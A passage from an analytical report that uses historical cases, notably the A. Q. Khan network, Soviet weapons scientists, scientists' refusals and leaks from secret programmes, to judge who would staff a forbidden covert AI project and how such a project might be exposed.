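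On 9 October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a meeting room that executives used. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, and his trial will begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). OpenAI says it found no proof that he took source code or customer data.

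A judge ordered the engineer held without bail as a flight risk. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors had pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. A recording of executives could contain plans and algorithmic insights, but not weights.

The closest recent parallel to a covert project comes from chipmaking, where tacit knowledge probably matters more than in software. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and export controls keep those machines out of China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype of such a machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype could generate the extreme ultraviolet light the process requires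 but had not yet produced a working chip.

Some of the engineers worked under false names, and one recruit recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using them. Several experienced people had evidently moved to the same place, and a project needs such a group when each specialist knows only one part of a machine. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Despite the false names, Reuters learned of the project from people who knew about it.

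## What does the A. Q. Khan network show?

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who learned about uranium enrichment while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. He used that knowledge to help Pakistan build a nuclear bomb, and later sold much the same technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A Dutch colleague suspected him as early as 1975 and reported him, but governments didn't shut down his business until about 28 years later.

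### What Khan took

Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs, and bomb-makers usually want a share of about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant links thousands of them. The machines must spin at that speed for years without breaking, which takes very strong metal and precise manufacturing. Urenco, a company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, used centrifuges at Almelo in the eastern Netherlands to make fuel for power stations.

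In 1972 Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. His post had a low security grade, so the Dutch security service, the BVD, ran only a simple administrative check on him, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten* (1979), a report by a committee of Dutch MPs. His studies of metals were not supposed to give him access to vital information. But in the autumn of 1974 he spent two weeks translating documents inside the Almelo plant. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and Khan had already written to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help.

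Khan went to Pakistan on leave in December 1975 and never returned to his job. What he took with him is still in dispute. In 1979, a working group of Dutch officials could not prove that he had deliberately taken secret data or passed any on. They thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him and saved considerable time, according to extracts published by Kernenergie in Nederland, a website on the history of Dutch nuclear power.

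In January 2006 the Dutch economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, told the lower house of parliament that Khan had probably taken no blueprints, only contacts with Urenco's suppliers and knowledge about them. Farah Karimi, an opposition MP, objected that inspectors had found blueprints in Iran that were supposed to be the same as those Khan took from the Netherlands. A VPRO radio investigation, *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005), had already reported that he took much more advanced technology than parliament knew about, and that the centrifuges found in Iran and Libya were based on it. The Washington Post had written in 1979 that he left with lists of subcontractors and "probably blueprints", according to *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian, 2007).

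Nobody seems to dispute that Khan knew the suppliers. This knowledge may have been nearly as valuable to Pakistan as the drawings, because Pakistan could learn from it which companies could make each difficult part. When the Dutch government finally published the working group's report in December 2005, it removed the suppliers' names. Brinkhorst explained that the names and the details of key components would together have amounted to a kind of shopping list, even for such old technology.

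### What he still needed

Khan soon took charge of Pakistan's enrichment project. He later said that his laboratory first enriched uranium, on a very small scale, in April 1978, a little over two years after he left the Netherlands. Pakistan did not produce enough for a bomb until the first half of the 1980s or slightly later. It first tested a bomb in May 1998, although politics probably explains much of that last delay.

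At first Pakistan could not make many of the parts, so it bought them. The US Embassy in The Hague's *The Khan Affair* (1980), a diplomatic cable, mentions the export of 6,500 special hard tubes from the Netherlands. Other purchases looked more ordinary. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, supplied spare parts for industrial cooling machines to a chemical firm in Islamabad. Brinkhorst told parliament that Philips had assumed the firm would use the parts itself, and that the question of whether the firm was a front came up only much later.

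At least 30 foreign companies and middlemen did business with Khan, according to *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007), a talk based on an International Institute for Strategic Studies study that Fitzpatrick edited. The Pakistani state authorised and paid for Khan's purchases for its own programme, and its embassies in Europe helped with them. Pakistan's buyers often paid up to 50% above the market price. Khan also wrote to former colleagues to ask for technical details, which suggests that he had not brought home everything he needed.

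Khan's later customers received designs and parts without hiring anyone who had spent years on the project. Iran obtained its first centrifuge drawings from the network in 1987, but did not test a machine with uranium gas until 1999. With Khan in charge, Pakistan had reached that stage in about two years. The difference is consistent with the evidence on tacit knowledge from the bomb programmes of the 1940s and 1950s, but Iran was also at war until 1988 and probably gave the work a lower priority than Pakistan had.

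The sale to Libya was the largest. Libya hired the network to make the centrifuges, assemble them elsewhere, and install and run them at a site outside Tripoli. Fitzpatrick calls this a full service from what had become an entirely private business, and notes that it would have kept Libya dependent on Khan's advice for many years. He also thought Libya might have had a bomb by 2007 if it had not given up its program in 2003. That date seems early, because Libya had been receiving machines and parts since 1997 and still had no working plant.

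### The colleague who reported him

Frits Veerman, who became Khan's best-known accuser, was a technical photographer at FDO and knew Khan well. By his own account, Khan asked him in 1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home, and more than once offered him a free ticket to Pakistan. Khan apparently hoped to recruit him.

Ministerie van BZK's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), an internal review by the Dutch interior ministry, gives the most careful chronology of what Veerman did next. In 1975 he phoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. He saw no sign of action, so he phoned again. The ministry could not establish whether he named Khan in these calls. In 1976 he raised the subject with his manager during a car journey, but only vaguely, because he knew the manager and Khan got on well.

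In September 1976, when it was clear that Khan would not return, the parent company's directors invited Veerman to a meeting, where he set out his suspicions in detail with a BVD officer in the room. In mid-1977 he showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of things that were state secrets. Veerman, who kept the letter, told the BVD two years later that a director had repeatedly asked him to hand it over, saying that it would be dangerous for FDO if the police got hold of it and that it would be better to burn it.

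On 7 October 1977 FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job on 1 July 1978. The national ombudsman concluded in 1986 that the dismissal was not directly connected with what he had told the BVD. In July 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority, the Huis voor Klokkenluiders, found it likely that his reports had led the company first to change his duties and then to dismiss him (Van Raak and Ollongren, 2020, *Vragen van het lid Van Raak*). The two findings are compatible, since a company can punish an employee for reporting to his managers without caring what he told the security service.

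Veerman died in February 2021, 43 years after the process of his dismissal began and seven months after the authority recognised him as a whistleblower. The interior minister wrote in a letter to parliament, *Integriteitsbeleid openbaar bestuur en politie* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022), that Veerman had done his civic duty and that she deeply regretted how long recognition had taken. She found no proof that the state itself had harmed him, and refused compensation.

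Veerman blamed the state as well as his employer, and this part of his story is harder to confirm. SP's *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), an article by a Dutch political party that supported him, describes an arrest and three days of interrogation in an Amsterdam prison. The interior ministry found a summons for him to appear at the prison as a witness for one day in February 1983, but no record of what happened. Veerman remembered about 30 interviews with the security service (BVD) or the police, while the BVD's files contain three with its own officers. The criminal file on Khan and some local police records are missing, and Veerman's account changed over time, so neither his version nor the official one is certain.

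Like him, many people who report wrongdoing suffer for it. About 90% of the people who asked the authority for advice in 2025 reported some form of retaliation, such as dismissal or the threat of it, according to Huis voor Klokkenluiders (2026). The share is probably lower among all Dutch employees who report wrongdoing, because those whose employers treat them well have less need of advice.

### Why nobody stopped Khan

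Others besides Veerman suspected Khan. In 1975 a security official at the Ministry of Economic Affairs had Khan moved away from centrifuge work because of his unusual interest in it. The BVD made further enquiries but could not show that he had obtained anything vital. Nobody arrested him, and he left the country a few months later.

The justice minister, Piet Hein Donner, defended this record in the 2006 Tweede Kamer debate. Under Dutch law, prosecutors needed firm evidence of a crime, and he said they had none until 1979, when it emerged that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. He added that Veerman had never been in contact with the prosecution service, so nobody could blame prosecutors for ignoring him. But Veerman had told his employer's directors in front of a BVD officer. Divided responsibility may help explain the failure. According to the 1979 committee report, the Ministry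 of Economic Affairs was responsible for the project's security, while the BVD was responsible for vetting its staff.

German television made the affair public in 1979, and Dutch officials then investigated. In November 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence, largely because of letters he had written asking for secret information. An appeal court annulled the verdict, without rejecting the substance of the case, because the summons had gone to an address where he was not living. Prosecutors closed the case in 1986 because Pakistan would not hand him over. Krista van Velzen, an opposition MP, told parliament that Khan had later visited the Netherlands several times, sometimes with official permission.

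Ruud Lubbers, economics minister in 1975 and prime minister in 1986, gave another explanation. According to Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005), he said the Dutch had held back in both years because the CIA wanted to learn more about Khan's activities. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* quotes him as saying the Americans preferred to let Khan go and follow him. Donner told parliament he knew of no source supporting this, and the US State Department declined to discuss it.

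Dirk van Delft, who wrote a sympathetic book about Veerman, doubts that the Netherlands could have stopped Khan simply by taking Veerman seriously, though he thinks better intelligence work by the BVD might have done so. When Veerman gave his detailed account in September 1976, Khan had been gone for nine months and could no longer be arrested. But the Dutch could still have warned Urenco's suppliers, since Pakistan had yet to do most of its buying.

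### The informants who did stop him

The network grew as it found new customers, and some of its suppliers began talking to intelligence services. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, had known Khan for decades, and his sons Urs and Marco also worked for the network. Urs helped run production of centrifuge parts at a factory in Malaysia. The company that owned the factory denied wrongdoing, and most of its workers probably did not know what they were making.

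Urs Tinner began passing information to the CIA in about 2000, and his father and brother later cooperated as well. In October 2003 American and British officials had the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship bound for Libya, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto. Searchers found containers full of centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory. Urs later told Swiss television that he had tipped off the Americans about the shipment.

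Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it was giving up its nuclear programme, and handed over equipment and documents that included a bomb design. Accounts differ on why it did so. Libyan officials had approached British intelligence in March, seven months before the seizure, and they had other reasons to want a deal, including sanctions and the invasion of Iraq. But the parts from the BBC China made it much harder for them to deny having a programme or to reveal only some of it. Libya's disclosures made it hard for Pakistan to protect Khan, who confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

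| Date | Event | Years since the first call |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Veerman makes his anonymous calls; officials move Khan to other work | 0 |
| September 1976 | Veerman gives details to company directors and a BVD officer | 1 |
| July 1978 | Veerman loses his job | 3 |
| 1979 | German television reports on Khan; Dutch officials investigate | 4 |
| November 1983 | A Dutch court convicts Khan in his absence | 8 |
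| 1986 | Prosecutors close the case | 11 |
| October 2003 | Officials seize the parts on the BBC China | 28 |
| December 2003 | Libya gives up its programme | 28 |
| February 2004 | Khan confesses | 29 |

Even the successful informants waited about three years for a publicly visible result. The CIA had some reason to wait, because an early arrest might have left the other suppliers free to continue, but the network kept trading while the agency watched. If Lubbers was right about 1975, an intelligence service had already chosen once to watch rather than seek an arrest, with a far worse outcome.

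Urs and Marco Tinner each spent more than three years in Swiss custody before their trial, although the Swiss government had destroyed many of the files in the case. All three Tinners were convicted in 2012 under a deal that sent none of them back to prison. Most of the network's other members fared better. Fitzpatrick counted about 40 people publicly identified as having worked with Khan, and only a few of them were in prison in 2007. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman and friend of Khan's, exported goods to him for much of three decades. In 2005 a court sentenced Slebos to a year in prison, with eight months suspended, and fined him €100,000.

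### How far does the comparison with AI go?

A secret project to train a new AI model resembles Khan's in that an experienced recruit saves time but can't replace money, engineers and specialised equipment. Brinkhorst said in 2006 that knowledge in people's brains is much harder to control than goods, and this is at least as true of algorithmic insights.

Stolen weights would leave less time for a warning than stolen centrifuge drawings did. The drawings were useless until someone had built the machines, so the Dutch and their allies had several years in which a warning could still have helped. A project that already had enough chips could run a stolen model the day the file arrived. If an AI company took as long to act as Veerman's employer did, an honest report would come too late to prevent anything, though it might still help inspectors find who had the model.

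The equipment would also leave a different trail. Khan's buyers had to approach dozens of firms for unusual parts, and each enquiry could make someone suspicious. A covert AI project mainly needs chips, which companies sell by the million for ordinary purposes, and a government might already own enough of them. But a single company, Nvidia, designs a large share of the best chips, so investigators could learn more from its sales records than from those of any one of Khan's suppliers.

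Khan's network was also vulnerable because it sold to foreign governments, which a state's AI project would not have to do. Each new customer meant more middlemen, shipments and people who could expose it. The Tinners were foreign contractors and Libya was a customer, so neither had the patriotic reasons to keep quiet that a Pakistani engineer might have had in a country that treated Khan as a national hero. A government that built AI for its own use, with its own citizens, would depend on fewer people like the Tinners.

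Fitzpatrick claims that every nuclear-armed country got important help from technology obtained elsewhere, so Khan's usefulness to Pakistan was not a fluke. How long he went uncaught is a weaker basis for generalising, because the Netherlands of the 1970s had no whistleblowers' authority. Dutch officials also did not yet see centrifuges as much of a danger, since the technology had become secret only early in that decade. Inspectors under an AI agreement would presumably know what they were looking for.

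The Khan case can't show how likely an insider is to come forward, or how likely anyone is to listen, because it is famous partly as a result of the network's collapse and Libya's decision to open its files. If the network had stopped selling in the 1990s, Veerman might have remained an unknown photographer with a grievance against his old employer, and the Tinners might never have had a shipment to report.

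## Who would join a forbidden project, and who would refuse?

A. Q. Khan offered Pakistan his help before anyone there asked. His colleague Frits Veerman, who saw some of the same drawings, never took the free ticket Khan offered him. Technical knowledge alone doesn't decide who joins a secret project. Pay, patriotism and belief in the work also matter. Some people join because a government forces them to, or because nobody tells them what they are building.

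### Why people join

A ban does little to deter people from joining a forbidden project when their own government runs it. Biopreparat was a network of Soviet institutes that secretly developed biological weapons after a 1972 treaty banned them. It employed tens of thousands of scientists and engineers at its peak, according to NDU Press (2023). Ken Alibek, one of its deputy directors, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. People who believe that don't think of themselves as cheats. Managers of a covert AI project could easily encourage a similar belief about a rival, since nobody can prove that the rival has no hidden chips.

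Governments can also force experts to work on a project. Stalin's government made Andrei Tupolev and other aircraft designers work in prison design offices, and in October 1946 it took more than 2,000 German specialists to the Soviet Union in a single operation. But a manager who understands less than a coerced expert will struggle to tell whether the expert is doing his best.

Other people don't know what they have joined. Most of the young women who ran uranium-separation machines at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War found out what they had been making when they heard the news about Hiroshima. Engineers who train an AI model would almost certainly know what it is, but they might not know that it is illegal if their manager showed them a forged permit.

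Pay is a weak incentive for now, because the best AI researchers already earn a great deal legally. A limit on AI development would eliminate many of those jobs and suddenly leave experts looking for work. Something similar happened to Soviet weapons scientists after 1991.

### Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. By 1996, staff at the country's second-largest nuclear research centre had gone more than five months without pay, according to PONARS Eurasia. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a biological weapons institute, wrote in his memoirs that he was so desperate for work in March 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

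The best evidence on how many others might have done the same comes from Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), which surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. In a lecture summarised in Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball reported that 21% said they would consider working in a "rogue" state, meaning Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Older scientists, women and people living near Moscow were less willing to go. Scientists who had done weapons research were neither more nor less willing than the rest.

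The survey has two large weaknesses. Russia's nuclear ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes, so the sample missed many of the people who knew most about bombs. Also, scientists who say they would consider a job abroad may not take one. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Most of those surveyed also put Russia's interests above their own and approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. A scientist with these views might refuse to work for a foreign government but agree to do the same work for her own.

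Specialists can also pass on their skills without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe institutes in Russia training foreign specialists. In 1998 the Russian government shut down one such programme, for Iranian students in St Petersburg.

### Paying people to stay

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow, the ISTC, to pay weapons scientists for peaceful research. A similar centre in Ukraine followed. Senior scientists earned $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. From 1994 to 2012 the Moscow centre paid $541 million to 75,180 scientists, according to its *Annual Report 2012*. That is about $7,200 each, or roughly a year's pay at the senior scientists' daily rate.

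Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, credited the centre with keeping thousands of weapons scientists at home. Ball's figures offer some support, since only 12% of scientists with Western grants would consider moving to one of the four states, compared with 25% of those without. But the grants were not assigned at random, and the scientists who won them may have had better prospects at home anyway. The centres' own programme also paid for the survey.

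The money also reached only some of the scientists it was meant for. In 2000, about 6,500 of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists worked on American-funded projects, and three-quarters of those 6,500 did so for four and a half months or less. Auditors had no right to ask what they did for the rest of the year. Four biological institutes under Russia's defence ministry never applied for funding.

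A parallel US Department of Energy programme had a worse fault. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined payments to about 6,450 scientists and found that more than half had never claimed experience with weapons of mass destruction. About 970 were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes told GAO that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, so a programme meant to reduce the danger from existing weapons experts may have helped to train new ones. The department later had its intelligence office check the names. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that Russia announced its withdrawal from the Moscow centre around 2011.

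A similar scheme for AI would be affordable. Paying each of the roughly 5,000 researchers at the top companies $500,000 to do permitted work would cost $2.5 billion a year. The Energy Department's experience suggests paying named individuals rather than their institutes. The work should probably also be fairly different from frontier training, because grants that kept those skills in practice would preserve the pool of people a covert project could recruit.

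### Five refusals

Scientists and engineers have refused military or dangerous work many times, but they have seldom stopped it.

| Case | Who refused | What happened to the work | Who did it instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1944 | One scientist | First bomb test seven months later | Colleagues who stayed |
| Göttingen declaration, 1957 | 18 leading physicists | West Germany built no bomb, but had already renounced building one | Nobody; American warheads stayed in the country |
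| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1985–86 | About 6,500 academics | Research continued | National laboratories, contractors and other academics |
| Asilomar moratorium, 1974–75 | Apparently everyone in the field | Stopped for seven months | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 Google staff protested; about a dozen resigned | Google left; the Pentagon continued | Palantir and other companies |

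Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds. Others, including Lise Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission, had turned down the work at the start.

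In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat gives the reasons his colleagues offered for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. A few agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

The head of security at Los Alamos confronted Rotblat's superior with a file of spying accusations against Rotblat. The accusations did not hold up, but the security chief still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. So the project lost one physicist, and the others had no example to follow.

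The Göttingen physicists, by contrast, refused publicly. In April 1957 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer played down the danger of tactical nuclear weapons, which he wanted for the West German army. A week later 18 physicists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, replied with a manifesto declaring that none of them would help to make, test or use nuclear weapons (University of Göttingen, *The Manifesto*). They were nearly the same people a German bomb project would have needed, and several had worked on Germany's uranium research during the war.

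But West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, so officially there were no weapons jobs for the physicists to refuse. Adenauer's party won a clear majority that September. Lorenz (2011) found in *Protest of the physicists* that moral duty and science policy were both among the signers' motives, and that they all gained prominence from the affair. Their refusal changed the public debate, but they never had to refuse a government that wanted them to build a bomb.

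The boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, was much larger. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had pledged not to work on it, including majorities in 59 physics departments, Physics Today reported. At Princeton, 42 of the 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics had signed, according to *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*, a 1985 news report.

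The programme had other people it could recruit. When its science office began recruiting academics in 1985, it quickly received about 3,000 enquiries. Much of the work took place outside universities, and missile-defence funding at Argonne, a national laboratory, was rising during the boycott, according to Physics Today (1986). The shield was never built, but its technical problems and the end of the Cold War explain this better than any shortage of physicists.

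The organisers also wanted political influence. *Interface with the Public*, a discussion of research ethics from the American Physical Society, points out that scientists who only wanted to refuse the money could have done so silently.

One of those who refused was Peter Hagelstein, the architect of the X-ray laser that had helped to inspire the Strategic Defense Initiative. He was hard to replace, and he resigned from the Livermore laboratory, as The Scientist's *So They Say* reported. Livermore continued the laser work for several years but never produced a weapon, though it might have failed even if he had stayed.

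The Asilomar moratorium is the clearest success of voluntary restraint. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. No one is known to have broken the moratorium before February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules. It helped that few laboratories could do the experiments, that leading researchers in the field had proposed the pause, and that it was short. But the norm held among scientists who published their work. In the same years the Soviet government was setting up and recruiting for Biopreparat, a secret programme intended partly to apply genetic engineering to weapons.

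In 2018 Google's staff objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. About 4,000 employees, perhaps 5% of the workforce, signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse in 2019 and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The protest changed what Google did for several years, but the company dropped its ban on weapons work in February 2025. The Pentagon lost little, because Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, took over much of the work, and Maven grew into a widely used military system.

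### What AI staff have promised so far

On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They did not yet ask any company to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and they did not promise to refuse any work.

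Signing also carried little risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter and that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Mowshowitz also reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The share was much higher among well-known researchers.

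The signers would probably split over an actual ban. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signer opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause.

They asked for government help partly because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would be safer if they all slowed. An engineer considering resignation faces much the same problem, since her employer can replace her.

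Some AI researchers have gone further and promised to refuse work. In 2018 thousands signed a pledge, organised by the Future of Life Institute, not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. Comparable pledges on frontier AI are hard to find. In early 2026, after the Pentagon had penalised Anthropic for refusing to loosen limits on the use of its AI, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist similar military pressure. But this was again a request to employers, not a promise to refuse work. The two companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

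Some people resign over safety, though often to join a competitor. Jan Leike co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control future AI systems. He left in May 2024, complained publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic the same month.

### When refusal binds

A covert project can usually survive many refusals because it needs so few of the people who could do the work. Suppose it needs 200 technical staff, as in the middle estimate above. If only the 5,000 researchers at the top companies were qualified, 96% of them would have to refuse before the project ran short. If 50,000 people were qualified, 99.6% would have to refuse. The boycott of missile defence, which was impressive for such a campaign, reached about 60% of the faculty in 20 of the best American physics departments, according to a newspaper report quoted in University of Auckland's *Statement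 on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*.

Refusals matter more when few people have the necessary skills. If fewer than 150 people can lead a frontier project, as David Luan thinks, refusal by most of them could delay a forbidden project or force it to aim lower. It also matters whether the people who refuse are in the country that is cheating. A Chinese state project would lose little if every researcher in California refused to join it, and the same is true of an American project and researchers in China.

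A shared norm helps because each person who refuses gives up less. Some of Rotblat's colleagues agreed with him but stayed to protect their careers. In 1974 a biologist who put off an experiment did not fall behind her rivals, because they were waiting too. A legal limit on AI could similarly help researchers who would like to stop but don't want to fall behind.

Legal penalties add fear of punishment and deter investors. Based on both effects, Scher speculates that 1% to 10% of frontier research effort would remain. No survey or model supports this estimate, and Scher says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced. At 1%, too few of the top companies' researchers would remain to staff the middle-sized project, but at 10% there would be more than enough.

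Scher also suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project. These might deter more people than they catch, since anyone who received a real offer couldn't rule out a trap.

A government running its own covert project, however, would protect its recruits and might punish those who refused.

### The selection problem

The people most likely to turn down a forbidden project are often the ones who would have reported it, so their refusal makes the project harder to expose.

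Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a fifth of the available engineers have serious objections to the project, and each objector has a 5% chance of reporting it in any year, compared with 0.5% for each of the others. A team of 250 picked at random would average 50 objectors and 3.5 reports a year. If every objector refused to join and managers filled the posts with other people, the average would fall to 1.25 reports a year.

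Refusals may also make a covert project more dangerous. Several of the industry's senior safety researchers signed the July letter, and people like them are presumably among the most likely to refuse illegal work. Without them, the project would have fewer staff inclined to notice an experiment going wrong or argue for stopping it.

Recruiters can't screen out every objector without leaving traces, however. If a fifth of the people they approached said no, they would need about 310 approaches to fill 250 posts, and some 60 people outside the project could tell an inspector about an odd job offer. Veerman, for example, declined to join Khan and then reported him. A careful recruiter would say little until a candidate had committed, but that increases the risk of hiring someone who objects once she learns the truth.

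People's reasons for joining can also stop applying. Someone who came for the money may leave, or talk for more of it. Rotblat joined to stop Hitler and left when Germany was no longer a threat, though he kept his reason to himself as ordered. Alibek toured American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and saw no sign of the weapons programme he had believed existed. He moved to the United States the following year and told American officials about Biopreparat. A government that lets a rival's experts visit its laboratories may therefore win over some of the people who joined a secret project because they feared that government.

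## How often have large secret programmes been exposed by their own people?

Ken Alibek worked on Soviet biological weapons for about 16 years before he spoke out, and only a handful of his tens of thousands of colleagues are known to have done the same. Other large secret programmes have also stayed hidden from the public for years, though rival governments usually learned of them sooner.

The years in the table run from roughly when each programme began. The staff figures are estimates and include many people who did not know the purpose of their work.

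| Programme and start | Staff | Years until a foreign government knew | Years until the public knew | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1939 | 9,000 | About 3 (Soviet Union); Germany did not find out during the war | 35 | Soviet spy; former officer's book |
| Manhattan Project, 1942 | 125,000 at peak | 0 | 3 | Soviet spies; official announcement |
| Israel's bomb, about 1958 | 2,700 at the main site | 2 (reactor); about 10 (weapons) | 2 (reactor); 12 (weapons); 28 (details) | Aerial photographs; press reports; Vanunu |
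| Biopreparat, 1974 | 30,000–40,000 | 15, after earlier suspicions | 18 | Pasechnik and Alibek; Russian admission |
| South Africa's bomb, about 1974 | A few hundred at a time | 3 | 3 (suspicion); 19 (confirmation) | Satellite photographs; president's announcement |
| Iraq's secret uranium enrichment, about 1981 | About 7,000 | 10 | 10 | Defector and inspectors, after a lost war |
| Iraq's biological weapons, about 1985 | Probably a few hundred | 5 (suspicion); 10 (proof) | 10 | Purchase records; Hussein Kamel |
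| Iran's Natanz site, about 2000 | Unknown | 2 or less | 2 | Exile group; original source disputed |
| Syria's reactor, about 2001 | Unknown | 6 | 7 | Photographs from an official's computer |
| NSA bulk surveillance, 2001 | Over 30,000 at the agency, many of whom did not know | Unknown | 4 (in part); 12 (in detail) | Anonymous officials; Snowden |
| Iran's Fordow site, about 2006 | Unknown | 3 or less | 3 | Western intelligence agencies |

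Exposure within two or three years is quick by the standards of this table, but a covert AI project might finish its work in that time.

### The Manhattan Project

Soviet intelligence was interested in American bomb research before the Manhattan Project formally existed. Clarence Hiskey, a chemist who later worked on the project, told the FBI he had met the Soviet agent Arthur Adams in a New York record shop in autumn 1941, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*. The project began in August 1942, but the army did not start to organise a fuller counterintelligence programme until February 1943 (Tagg 2016, *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project*).

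The army's agents had an enormous number of people to watch. The project had 125,310 staff at its peak in June 1944, and workers came and went so quickly that about 485,000 had passed through it by August 1945, Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* The vast majority did not know what the project was for, according to Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*

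Agents on the wartime atomic bomb project investigated more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached someone who should not have had it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most were careless remarks, but some were false alarms. In one case, several clergymen in the American South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

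The agents also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage, but during the war they caught none of the four Soviet spies who worked at Los Alamos. The project's 1944 internal history nevertheless concluded that the agents had prevented any substantial loss, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*.

Investigators identified Klaus Fuchs in 1949 from deciphered Soviet cables. His arrest led the FBI to his courier, who led it to David Greenglass, an army machinist. Ted Hall's name did not become public until 1995, when the US government released the cables. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified the fourth spy, an army engineer named Oscar Seborer, from a few dozen pages in a huge release of FBI files. The FBI had known about Seborer since 1955 because one of its informants was friendly with the lawyer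 who had been his go-between. The lawyer wrote on a piece of paper that Seborer had given the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the paper.

The American public learned much less than Moscow did. In March 1944 a newspaper reporter on holiday in New Mexico published an article that named Los Alamos, its location and its director, but did not mention an atomic bomb. The head of wartime censorship later called the project the "best-kept single secret of the war". History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* cites Wellerstein's contrary view that the army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an open secret in Washington.

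### Why Bletchley Park stayed secret

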